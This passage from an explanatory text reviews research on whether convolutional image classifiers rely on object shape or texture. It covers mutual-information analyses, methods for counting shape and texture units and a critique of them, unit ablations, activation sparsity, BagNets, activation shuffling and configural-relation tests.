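A probe tests how a layer's activations relate to the image, but not how they relate to the network's answer. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) studied the image, the activations and the answer together. They trained a 10-layer ResNet to identify 2,000 artificial faces, generated by a 3D model that let them vary a face's shape and surface texture separately. The full set of 26 million images varied in expression, age, lighting and viewpoint, and the network identified over 99.9% of the test images correctly.

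Xu and colleagues then added random variation to two of the faces. Moderate shape changes left accuracy at 100%, whereas comparable texture changes lowered it by about 55%. Shape noise more than five times as strong produced grotesque faces, but the network still gave the original identity in 97% of cases for one face and 94% for the other.

To find out which features affected the output, they used mutual information. This measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. If $S$ is a feature of the image, such as the position of a point on the jaw, and $R$ is the activation of the output unit for that face, then

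$$\text{MI}(S;R)=H(S)+H(R)-H(S,R),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. For one face, the output varied with the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead, and with the colour of the skin around the mouth. Shape therefore affected the network's score for this face even though moderate shape noise never changed its decision.

The last step brings in a hidden layer. Xu and colleagues took the layer just below the output, where the network averages over positions, and summarised its activity $L$ by six components that explained 26–30% of the variance. They then calculated how much of the information about a feature the layer and the output share:

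$$\text{Red}(S;L;R)=\text{MI}(S;L)+\text{MI}(S;R)-\text{MI}(S;\,L,R).$$

The last term is the information about the feature in the layer and the output together. Subtracting it leaves the overlap, which Xu and colleagues call redundancy.

The first version of the giraffe classifier, which ignores its neck unit N, shows what measuring redundancy adds to a probe. Suppose long and short necks are equally common, so neck length carries one bit of information, and neck length is independent of the coat. A probe could decode that bit from N, but the redundancy is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 bits, because the classifier's answer carries no information about the neck. If the answer depended only on the neck, the redundancy would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

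In the face network, only some of the features that the hidden layer represented also had this link to the output. This finding is more specific than decodability, and it depends on the controlled faces. In ordinary photographs of giraffes, long necks and brown patches occur together, so a network's answer would carry information about the neck even if the network used only the patches.

The control was incomplete, though, because the random variation changed whole patterns of facial shape. A point on the cheek may have moved together with a point on the jaw, so the cheek could appear to matter even if only the jaw affected the output.

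Redundancy also can't identify which part of a layer produces the answer. Suppose two units both represent the neck perfectly, but the classifier uses only one. Each unit shares one bit with the answer, so the measure gives both the same value, even though deleting the unused unit wouldn't change the answer.

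## Finding shape-related units and removing them

The most direct way to test whether a network's answer depends on a unit is to remove the unit and see whether the answer changes. To test for shape this way, researchers must first choose which units to remove, and ResNet-50's last stage alone has 2,048. Islam and colleagues ranked these units by how closely their activations follow shape or texture, estimated how many of the layer's dimensions encode each cue, and then removed the top-ranked units. The formula behind their estimates would assign hundreds of dimensions to shape even in a layer of random noise, so the estimates are not reliable counts of units that encode shape.

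### Ranking units with pairs of images

Islam and colleagues took photographs of single objects and used AdaIN to redraw each one in the same five textures. They then formed two kinds of image pair. A shape pair shows the same photograph in two textures, such as a woven horse and the same horse in a bubbly texture. A texture pair shows objects from different categories in the same texture, such as a woven horse and a woven bus.

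For each unit $i$, they recorded its activation $a_i$ on the first image of a pair and $a_i'$ on the second. They then calculated the correlation across many pairs, which is the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_i'$:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i,a_i')}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_i'}.$$

A unit that responds to a contour regardless of surface texture has a high correlation across shape pairs, because its activation on the woven horse predicts its activation on the bubbly horse. A unit that responds only to a woven texture has a high correlation across texture pairs.

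The justification comes from mutual information. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve, the correlation sets a lower limit on how much one activation reveals about the other:

$$\text{MI}(a_i;a_i')\ge-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_i^2).$$

With logarithms to base 2, a correlation of 0.8 gives −½ log(0.36), or about 0.74 bits. A correlation of 0.4 gives only 0.13 bits.

The assumption that activations follow a bell curve is doubtful, since activations after a ReLU are never negative and are often exactly zero. But the counts don't use the bound directly. They use the correlations themselves, so a correlation of −0.8 cancels one of 0.8, even though the bound treats the two as equally informative.

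"Shape" in this method covers everything that stays the same when AdaIN changes the texture. That includes the object's contours, but also its position and the layout of the background. A unit that responds to a horizon could therefore rank as a shape unit.

### Turning correlations into counts

To get from correlations to counts, Islam and colleagues gave shape and texture one score each, by summing the correlations over all $N$ units. A third score, for a "residual" that stands for everything else, has the highest possible value. A softmax then divides the layer's dimensions among the three:

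$$N_k=\left\lfloor N\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), who used it for a different purpose in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. They were training a second network to rearrange a layer's activations into blocks, one for each concept, and used the formula to set the width of each block. It is a reasonable way to divide a fixed width, but its result is not a count of units that individually passed a test.

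The formula printed in both papers sums the correlations across units, and it can't have produced the published counts. If the average shape correlation were 0.9, the shape score for 2,048 units would be about 1,843, and the residual's would be 2,048. After the softmax, the residual's share would be $e^{205}$ times shape's, leaving practically nothing for shape. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023), which applied the estimate to 624 networks, averages the correlations instead, so the scores lie between −1 and 1 and the residual's score is 1.

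On this scaling, we can calculate what happens when a layer's activations have no relation to either shape or texture. Both correlations are zero, so each factor gets

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0+e^0+e^1}=\frac{1}{2+e}\approx21.2\%,$$

which is 434 of 2,048 dimensions.

An example from Esser and colleagues shows the same effect in a trained network. Their network classified coloured digits, and its answers hardly depended on colour. The estimate assigned 22 of the layer's 64 dimensions to the digit and 11 to colour. If we work backwards through the averaged formula, those 11 dimensions correspond to an average colour correlation of about −0.04.

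### What 349 shape dimensions means

The table below gives the published counts for several networks with 2,048 units in the last stage. The two right-hand columns give the average correlations that would produce those counts on the averaged scaling. BagNet-33 and BagNet-9 classify images from patches 33 and 9 pixels wide.

| Network and training images | Shape | Texture | Implied shape correlation | Implied texture correlation |
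|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, both, then ImageNet again | 376 | 640 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| BagNet-33, ImageNet | 284 | 825 | −0.20 | 0.87 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | 841 | −0.22 | 0.90 |

The standard ResNet-50's 349 is lower than the 434 that random noise would get. Shape correlations can be negative because of how the pairs are made. There are only five textures, and the two images in a shape pair never share one. Suppose a unit responds only to texture and its activation on the first image is above average. The second image has one of the other four textures, and the unit's average activation on those four must be below its overall average. This unit's correlation is exactly −¼ across all shape pairs and 1 across texture pairs.

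A layer made up entirely of such units would therefore get a shape share of

$$\frac{e^{-0.25}}{e^{-0.25}+e+e}\approx12.5\%$$

and a texture share of 43.7%. ResNet-50's first stage has 64 units. Rounding down gives 8 for shape and 27 for texture, or 12.5% and 42.2%, and these are exactly the figures that Islam and colleagues report for the first stage:

| Stage | Shape, ImageNet | Texture, ImageNet | Shape, Stylized-ImageNet | Texture, Stylized-ImageNet |
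|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

The formula would give 12.5% even if no units encoded shape, but Islam and colleagues take the early figures to mean that a moderate percentage of units in those stages do. The match between those figures and 12.5% suggests that Islam and colleagues averaged the correlations, as Oliveira and colleagues did. A 2,048-unit layer that responded only to texture would get 256 shape dimensions. BagNet-9 has 20 more than that, and ResNet-50 has 93 more.

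The differences between networks are more useful than the counts themselves. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the residual's score, and they recommend comparing networks instead. Training on stylized images left the first three stages almost unchanged and raised the shape share of the last stage from 17.0% to 26.2%, which supports their conclusion that such training mainly affects the late stages. The BagNets' shape counts were also low, as expected.

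Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the estimate is related to behaviour. For each of their 624 networks, they divided the shape count by the sum of the shape and texture counts, and compared this ratio with the network's shape bias on cue-conflict images. The correlation was 0.66, even though the two measures used different images, so the estimate reflects something relevant to the networks' decisions. However, the ratio accounts for less than half of the variation in shape bias, and the correlation was much weaker within some families of networks.

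They also found that shape counts fall as texture counts rise, with a correlation of −0.91, and interpreted this as competition between the two kinds of feature. The method itself produces some of this correlation, because the three shares must add up to 100%.

An appendix table in Islam and colleagues' paper, which compares ResNet-50 with AlexNet and VGG-16, appears to contain two copying errors. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, it lists shares of 14.1% for shape and 40.2% for texture, which are the network's second-stage figures. For VGG-16, it lists 15.3% and 37.9%, which are identical to ResNet-50's fourth-stage figures. The text beside the table gives VGG-16 counts of 710 shape units and 1,321 texture units, which are 17.3% and 32.3% of its 4,096 units. With the corrected figures, all three ImageNet-trained networks have shape shares between 17% and 18%, although their shape bias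 ranges from 17% to 43%.

A layer with more shape dimensions doesn't necessarily encode the object's outline better. The network trained on stylized images had more shape dimensions than the standard one, but a slightly lower silhouette score on ordinary photographs. In their conference slides, Islam and colleagues conclude that shape-biased models "do not encode global object shape", though the silhouette scores suggest that the models encode an incomplete outline.

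### Removing the top-ranked units

Islam and colleagues then tested whether the ranking identifies units that matter. They set the top 100, 200 or 300 units for each factor to zero and ran the read-outs that mark the object's silhouette or label each pixel with a category. They didn't retrain the read-outs. The table shows the scores for both networks on ordinary photographs.

| Units removed | Silhouette, ImageNet | Categories, ImageNet | Silhouette, Stylized-ImageNet | Categories, Stylized-ImageNet |
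|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| 100 shape | 68.8 | 46.4 | 64.6 | 37.1 |
| 100 texture | 69.3 | 44.7 | 65.7 | 39.2 |
| 100 residual | 68.3 | 46.7 | 64.7 | 37.3 |
| 300 shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| 300 residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

Removing 100 shape units lowers the score on silhouettes by 11.8 points for the network trained on stylized images and by 1.8 points for the standard network. This difference may not mean that the first network depends much more on its shape units, because the baselines don't seem to be comparable. Elsewhere in the paper, the standard network's scores of 70.6 and 50.9 come from a one-layer read-out, while the other network's scores of 76.4 and 53.7 come from a three-layer read-out.

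The researchers may have used a different read-out for each network throughout. Alternatively, only the top row for the stylized network may come from the larger read-out. That would explain why removing any 100 units, even residual ones, lowers this network's silhouette score by 11 or 12 points, while removing another 200 residual units lowers it by only 2.4 more.

Comparing the rows for 100 and 300 units avoids the doubtful baseline. Islam and colleagues do this for shape units and find that the category score falls by 11.3 points in the stylized network and 8.4 in the standard one. They take this as evidence that the stylized network relies more on shape units. But the stylized network also loses more in the same comparison for texture units, where the scores fall by 11.3 and 7.1 points.

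The silhouette scores are even harder to reconcile with the labels. Removing 300 shape units lowers the score more than removing 300 texture units in the standard network, but less in the network trained to favour shape. The latter network's score also rises slightly, from 57.3 to 58.6, when 300 shape units are removed instead of 200. Differences of a few points in this table may therefore be noise.

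A companion experiment is a cleaner test because it lets the read-outs adapt. Islam and colleagues kept only the top-ranked shape or texture units and trained new read-outs on them. The texture units gave better scores than the shape units in the standard network, but worse scores in the stylized network. The ranking thus captures a real difference between the networks. However, if even object silhouettes are easier to recover from the standard network's texture units, a high rank for shape is a poor guide to which units carry an object's outline.

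In both experiments, the scores show only which units a read-out needs to label pixels. They don't show how ResNet-50 itself classifies images, because its classifier never receives the altered activations.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, passed altered activations to the rest of the network and recorded its outputs. Their Top-K operation kept every unit but set most of its activations to zero, leaving only the strongest across all positions in the image (for example, the top 10%).

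When Li and colleagues kept only the strongest activations in an already trained AlexNet and VGG-16, shape bias on cue-conflict images rose considerably. With 10% or 20% of activations kept, it matched or exceeded that of the vision transformers in the comparison. They conclude that the strongest activations mainly encode structure and the weaker ones mainly encode texture.

They supported this with texture synthesis, which uses the measure $G$ from style transfer to generate an image with the same texture statistics as a photograph. Leaving the strongest activations out of $G$ removed much of the recognisable structure from the generated images. When they reconstructed a photograph directly from its activations, the strongest ones gave the broad layout of the scene and the weaker ones gave fine local texture.

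At least part of the change in shape bias has a simpler explanation. Suppose a layer has 100 positions. One unit responds to fur, which covers the whole image, and has an activation of 1 at every position. Another responds to an ear and has an activation of 10 at five positions. A later unit that adds up the positions receives 100 from the fur unit and 50 from the ear unit. If the Top-K operation keeps only the highest 10% of each unit's activations, the later unit receives 10 from the fur unit and 50 from the ear unit. The operation has weakened the response that was spread across the image and left the concentrated one intact. This effect should be particularly strong in cue-conflict images, where the texture also covers the background.

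This would be a real effect on the network's decision, but it wouldn't show that strong activations are dedicated to shape. The operation would also keep a small patch of distinctive texture, and it might remove a long contour. The rise in shape bias could also come partly from the network giving fewer texture answers.

Li and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with this operation. They used two sets of ten ImageNet categories and tested the networks on ordinary and stylized versions of the images. For the last row of the table, they replaced each unit's surviving activations with their average, which preserves where the unit responded strongly but not how strongly.

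| Training | First set | First set, stylized | Second set | Second set, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Top 20% kept | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Top 20% kept and averaged | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

These are absolute accuracies, so they are better evidence than the ratio. Keeping only the strongest activations improved accuracy on stylized images by 6.1 and 7.3 points without lowering it on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues infer from the last row that the locations of strong responses matter more than their exact values. That fits the results on the first set, but in the second set averaging removed most of the gain. Both sets are small, and the researchers say the categories have distinctive shapes, so the improvement may be smaller on all of ImageNet.

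### Removing a direction instead of a unit

Both kinds of removal assume that a unit or an activation belongs mainly to one cue. Suppose that $h$ stands for shape and $t$ for texture, and that a layer has two units with activations

$$u_1=h+t,\qquad u_2=h-t.$$

Neither unit is a shape unit. Setting $u_1$ to zero leaves only $h-t$, so the next layer can no longer separate shape from texture. But the sum of the two units is $2h$ and their difference is $2t$. If we replace $u_1$ with $(u_1-u_2)/2$ and $u_2$ with $-(u_1-u_2)/2$, the layer becomes $(t,-t)$, which removes shape completely and leaves texture as it was.

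Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, developed a method for finding such directions. The method learns a transformation that splits a layer's directions into three groups, one for each of two functions and a residual group. The transformation can be a reordering of the units, a rotation, or a more general linear map. They judge the result by double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience under which removing either function's group should impair that function and spare the other.

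They applied this test to recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks. One task required responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In one type of network, removing individual units gave a dissociation score of 0.00, which would suggest that the tasks share all their mechanisms. But removing rotated directions gave 0.37, and removing directions found with the general linear map gave 0.47. Failing to separate two functions by removing single units therefore doesn't show that they are inseparable.

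For vision models, Saha and colleagues separated "content" from "style" using pairs much like those of Islam and colleagues, with the same scene in different styles and different scenes in the same style. They then checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the content directions show the same scene, and whether those in the style directions share its style. This retrieval test shows what information the directions hold, but not how removing them would change a classifier's answer. "Content" also includes an object's identity and the layout of the scene, as well as the object's shape.

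Esser and colleagues had tested more directly how such features affect a classifier's decision. They trained their rearranging network on a ResNet-50 that classified animal faces, with separate blocks for greyscale, for the roundness of contours and for everything else. They then varied one block at random while keeping the others fixed, converted the result back into ordinary activations and passed it to the classifier. Changes in roundness often altered the predicted animal, while changes in greyscale had little effect.

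This experiment intervenes inside the network and measures the effect on the network's own answer, so it supports the claim that this classifier uses contours to some degree. However, the roundness block comes from pairs of images made by style transfer, using a sketch of round curves as one style and a sketch of angular ones as the other. The block may therefore include other things that the transfer changed, and roundness is itself only a local property of a contour.

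### Designing a decisive ablation

A test of whether ResNet-50's decisions depend on its shape units should use the network's own category scores. In the last stage, we can calculate the effect without running an experiment. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the units' average activations $\bar a_k$, so setting unit $k$ to zero changes the score of category $c$ by exactly

$$\Delta s_c=-w_{ck}\,\bar a_k.$$

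A unit can have a shape correlation of 0.9 and still contribute almost nothing to the "cat" score if its weight for that category is small. To measure the contribution of a unit in an earlier stage, the researcher has to run the rest of the network, because the unit's activation passes through further ReLUs.

The test also needs a comparison with random units. Removing any 300 units may lower accuracy, and strongly active units will usually matter more than weak ones, whatever they respond to. The random units should therefore match the shape units in average activation and typical contribution to the scores. Drawing many such sets shows how much the effect varies by chance. The units should be ranked on one set of images and tested on another, because the ranking partly reflects chance properties of the images used to produce it.

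Testing the effect of removing shape units requires both cue-conflict images and ordinary photographs. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that cue-conflict images alone don't measure how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. Removing shape units might make a network answer by shape less often on cue-conflict images but not change its answers on photographs, where texture supports the same answer as shape.

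The table below shows what a clear result could look like. The first row contains the figures Hermann and colleagues measured for a standard ResNet-50, and the other rows are invented.

| Units removed | Shape matches | Texture matches | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| 200 shape units | 4% | 47% | 70% |
| 200 texture units | 12% | 25% | 60% |
| 200 matched random units | 11% | 46% | 74% |

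Here, removing shape units mainly reduces shape answers, and removing texture units mainly reduces texture answers. Removing shape units lowers accuracy on photographs more than removing random units does, so ordinary recognition depends on shape units too.

The shape-bias ratio alone would be misleading. Removing texture units would raise it from 19.5% to 32%, even though the network gives nearly the same number of shape answers as before. Kim and colleagues give a more extreme example, where a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy has the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%.

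Real results are unlikely to be so clear, partly because of the images. Burgert and colleagues found pieces of contour in the texture cue, so removing units that respond to contours could also reduce texture answers, even if the ranking had identified those units correctly.

A removal that changes nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. Suppose the giraffe classifier has two identical neck units, $N_1$ and $N_2$, and computes its giraffe score as $3P+N_1+N_2$. For a giraffe with a plain coat, $P=0$ and $N_1=N_2=5$, so the giraffe score is 10 and the zebra score is 0. Removing either neck unit lowers the giraffe score to 5, and the answer is still "giraffe". Removing both lowers it to 0, tying with zebra. Someone who removed one unit at a time and recorded only the answers, not the scores, would wrongly conclude that the neck doesn't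 matter.

Recording the scores as well as the answers would show the drop from 10 to 5. In a deeper network, a later ReLU or pooling step can hide even that drop, because the maximum of two equal activations stays the same when one is removed. The researcher should therefore remove progressively larger groups of related units, or the whole direction they share, and compare each step with matched random removals. If the answers still follow shape, the ranking may have missed the units responsible.

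## Testing whether the arrangement of parts matters

If a network stops recognising horses after researchers remove its shape units, it may have lost the ability to detect the horse's overall form, or only its ears and hooves. Researchers can't tell which by testing the network on ordinary photographs, because a horse's parts nearly always appear in the same arrangement. A network that adds up evidence for ears, hooves and a mane could give the same answers as one that also depends on where each part lies.

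To test whether arrangement matters, researchers have to rearrange an object's parts without changing them, which is hard to do by cutting up an image. Burgert and colleagues cut images into a grid and shuffled the squares, which breaks contours and adds borders. Baker and colleagues scrambled silhouettes, which also breaks the outline wherever two parts were joined. Other researchers have built networks that can't use arrangement, shuffled activations inside a network instead of squares in an image, or generated pictures whose pieces form a different animal when rearranged.

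### A network that can't use arrangement

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify photographs from small patches alone. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which combine units at a single position and so don't widen the receptive field. In the three resulting networks, called BagNets, the last convolutional units have receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The widest covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

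For each patch $x_p$, a BagNet computes 2,048 activations, $f(x_p)$. It multiplies them by the classifier's weights for category $c$ to get that patch's evidence for the category, then averages over all $P$ patches:

$$s_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}w_c\cdot f(x_p).$$

In a BagNet, each patch contributes the same evidence wherever it lies and whatever surrounds it. As Brendel and Bethge point out, five unconnected wheels would give the network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. ResNet-50 also averages over positions, but the arrangement of parts can affect its activations before the averaging.

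With 17-pixel patches, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet's. With 33-pixel patches, they included it for 87.6%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's first choice was correct for 41%, 55% and 61% of photographs with the three patch sizes. The standard ResNet-50's first choice is correct for about 76%.

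A network can therefore classify most ImageNet images without using the arrangement of parts more than 33 pixels apart. Some of the local evidence isn't part of the object. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. The 15-point gap between the best BagNet and ResNet-50 could come from arrangement or from single parts wider than 33 pixels, such as a whole head.

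### How closely standard networks resemble BagNets

The accuracy of BagNets doesn't show that ResNet-50 works the same way, so Brendel and Bethge compared the behaviour of BagNets with that of standard networks. The category scores of the 33-pixel BagNet correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.88, while the correlation for the 9-pixel version was 0.70. This is weak evidence that the networks work the same way, because any two networks that classify the same photographs well tend to give similar scores.

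They also used texture synthesis to scramble photographs while roughly preserving their local features. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. The method matches statistics of a network's activations, so it may preserve exactly what VGG-16 uses. It doesn't work well with ResNets, so there is no comparable figure for ResNet-50.

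A third test measured whether distant parts of an image affect the score independently. The researchers divided each photograph into squares and blanked out every second square in every second row, first one at a time and then all together. If the network simply adds up local evidence, the total loss must equal the sum of the separate losses:

$$s(x)-s(x_{\text{all blanked}})=\sum_i\big(s(x)-s(x_{i\text{ blanked}})\big).$$

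Suppose a wheel adds 2 to the "bike" score and a saddle adds 3. Blanking both then lowers the score by 5, the sum of the separate losses. If the network instead gives 5 points only when both are present, blanking either or both lowers the score by 5, so the separate losses add up to 10. For VGG-16, the sum of the separate losses closely matched the loss from blanking everything at once when the blanked squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions over longer distances.

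A network that uses the relative positions of distant parts must have interactions between those parts, but interactions alone don't show that it uses their positions. The network in the example needs both a wheel and a saddle, but it would still respond if the saddle were underneath the wheel.

In the last comparison, Brendel and Bethge blanked the 100 small squares that ranked highest in a BagNet's heatmap, about 13% of the image. ResNet-50's average probability for its top category fell to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the BagNet. Blanking squares selected by four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself had less effect, leaving probabilities of 0.38 to 0.55. ResNet-50 evidently relies on many of the same small regions as a BagNet. But blanking an eye also disrupts the arrangement of the face, so this test can't show whether ResNet-50 uses those regions separately or together.

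Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part". The evidence is much stronger for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50.

### Shuffling activations instead of pixels

Researchers can avoid cutting through an ear by shuffling a unit's activation map after the unit has responded to the ear. This changes the position of the response but not its value. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) describes an early version that moved all the activations at one position together. Shuffling the first layer's activations made them much less useful for classification, but the loss became smaller in higher layers.

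Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, also retrained networks with the shuffling in place. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and shuffled the inputs to the last 30% of the convolutional layers.

| Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 74.10% |
| Intact | Shuffled | 23.49% |
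| Shuffled | Shuffled | 74.07% |
| Shuffled | Intact | 73.74% |

The ordinary network depended on the positions of its activations in those layers, since shuffling them at test time cut its accuracy by two thirds. But a network trained and tested without those positions learned the task equally well. ResNet-50 also did nearly as well when Fan and colleagues shuffled some of its layers in both training and testing. Its accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points with about 30% of its layers shuffled, and by 2.48 points with about half shuffled.

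The fall to 23.49% probably exaggerates how much VGG-16 uses the arrangement of parts. Fan and colleagues shuffled each unit's map separately, so the activations for an ear's outline and its fur ended up in different places. This destroyed combinations of features within a part as well as the arrangement of parts.

The good results after retraining have a different limitation. Units in late layers can already depend on much of the image, especially when it is only 32 pixels wide, so earlier layers could have encoded the arrangement of parts in the strength of those units' activations before the shuffling.

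### Controlling the size of the parts

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, dealt with both problems by limiting the receptive field before the shuffle and moving all the activations at a position together. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a base network whose last convolutional units have receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, then freeze its weights.
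2. Replace its classifier with a follow-up network, whose 3 × 3 convolutions combine activations from across the image.
3. Train the follow-up network with the base network's activations either in their original positions or in a fixed random order.

With an 11-pixel base network, for example, only the follow-up network, which comes after the shuffle, can use the arrangement of larger pieces. Farahat and colleagues built these networks from the same kind of blocks as ResNet-50 and trained them from scratch on three datasets: 37,322 photographs of animals in 50 categories, 75,471 hand-drawn sketches in 125 categories, and ImageNet.

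Adding a follow-up network with the positions intact greatly improved accuracy on sketches when the base network had a small receptive field, but helped only a little on ImageNet and the animal photographs. A control with only 1 × 1 convolutions, which can't combine positions, improved accuracy slightly, so the extra layers alone didn't produce the gain. When the researchers trained the follow-up network on shuffled positions, the improvement disappeared for both sets of photographs and shrank for sketches. The follow-up network had therefore learned to use arrangement, especially for sketches, which have no surface texture to use instead.

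They then took follow-up networks trained on intact positions and shuffled the activations only at test time. Accuracy fell sharply on sketches, less on ImageNet and least on the animal photographs. Swapping only neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, which suggests that accuracy fell because the overall arrangement changed, not just because the activations were disturbed.

The effect of shuffling also varied widely between ImageNet categories. Farahat and colleagues measured each category's F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, and divided the score after shuffling by the score before. With the 11-pixel base network, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras were among the least affected categories, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. A single average for reliance on arrangement would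 obscure these differences, since one network can classify zebras by their stripes and locomotives by how their parts fit together.

Farahat and colleagues also tested how large these arrangements are. Even on sketches, widening the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels, which covers about 4% of the image's area, had a limited effect on accuracy. They then searched for the smallest part of each image that a network could still classify. They cropped the image to 75% of its height and width from each corner, enlarged the crops to full size, and repeated this with every crop that the network classified correctly. Networks with wide receptive fields usually recognised smaller crops than networks with narrow ones. A zebra's face or a patch of its stripes could be enough.

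Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, but don't use global shape. The first claim is well supported, at least for the networks in the study. The second is less secure because the crop test measures what is sufficient for recognition. A network that recognises a zebra from its face alone might still use the animal's overall shape when the whole animal is visible, just as the giraffe classifier could use either the neck or the patches.

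### Learning relations between shapes

A stricter question is whether a network can learn a spatial relation and apply it to unfamiliar shapes. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, tested this with AlexNet and ResNet-50, both already trained on ImageNet. They used artificial images and three tasks:

- **Same or different.** Each image contained two smooth, irregular outlines, drawn from a set of 20 and varying in size and position. The network had to decide whether they had the same shape.
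- **Inside or outside.** Each image contained one closed outline, 22 open fragments and a red dot. The network had to decide whether the dot was inside the closed outline.
- **More or fewer.** Each image contained two polygons with three to five sides, one of them marked by a red dot. The network had to decide whether the marked polygon had more sides than the other.

Baker and colleagues retrained either all the layers of each network or only AlexNet's final layer. Retraining only the final layer tested whether ImageNet training had already provided the necessary features. They then changed the shapes but kept the relation. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

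| Task | AlexNet, final layer | AlexNet, all layers | ResNet-50, all layers | AlexNet (all layers), new shapes | ResNet-50, new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 54.4% | 82.2% | 56.0% | 50–58% | 45–50% |
| Inside or outside | 51.0% | 74.0% | 99.8% | 57–65% | 60–77% |
| More or fewer | 84.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

(The paper's abstract links the 82.2% to retraining the final layer alone, but the results section gives it for retraining all the layers.)

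People learned from 150 examples with feedback, without being told the rule. Six people did each of the first two tasks, and twelve did the third. In the same-or-different task, they reached about 90% accuracy within 100 examples. In all three tasks, their accuracy on new shapes was not significantly lower than at the end of training. The groups were small, but their results differed greatly from the networks' results.

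Baker and colleagues propose that the networks in the polygon task may instead have learned to use the corner angles, which are 60° in an equilateral triangle and 108° in a regular pentagon. A wide angle near the dot would then favour "more". The new polygons had six, eight or ten sides, with angles of 120°, 135° and 144°, all wider than any in training. A network using this rule should answer "more" every time, and the fully retrained AlexNet did.

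These failures are compatible with the results of Farahat and colleagues, because recognising a locomotive doesn't require an abstract relation. The weights of InceptionV1's car unit suggest that a network can learn that a certain kind of window belongs above a certain kind of wheel. It can learn this without being able to apply "above" to any other pair of objects. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction between concrete relations, which are tied to particular features, and abstract ones.

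The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven, because the participants had years of experience with sameness and enclosure, while the networks learned the first task from only 20 outlines. Baker and colleagues expect that a more varied training set would help only with shapes that resemble those in the set. Training on hundreds of very different kinds of outline would test that prediction.

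### Two animals from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues tested the recognition of familiar objects by changing only the arrangement of an image's pieces. They generated pairs of images in which both images contain the same 16 squares in different orders. In one pair, for example, the squares form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

They made these visual anagrams with a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until the image fits a written description. At each step, the procedure is:

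1. Estimate which noise to remove to make the current image look more like a wolf.
2. Rearrange the squares and estimate which noise to remove to make the result look more like an elephant.
3. Put the second estimate back into the original order and add it to the first.
4. Remove the combined noise from the image.

The finished set has 72 pairs showing nine kinds of animal. If $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two images in pair $i$, and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ their correct labels, the configural shape score of a network $f$ is the share of pairs in which it gets both right:

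$$\text{CSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big].$$

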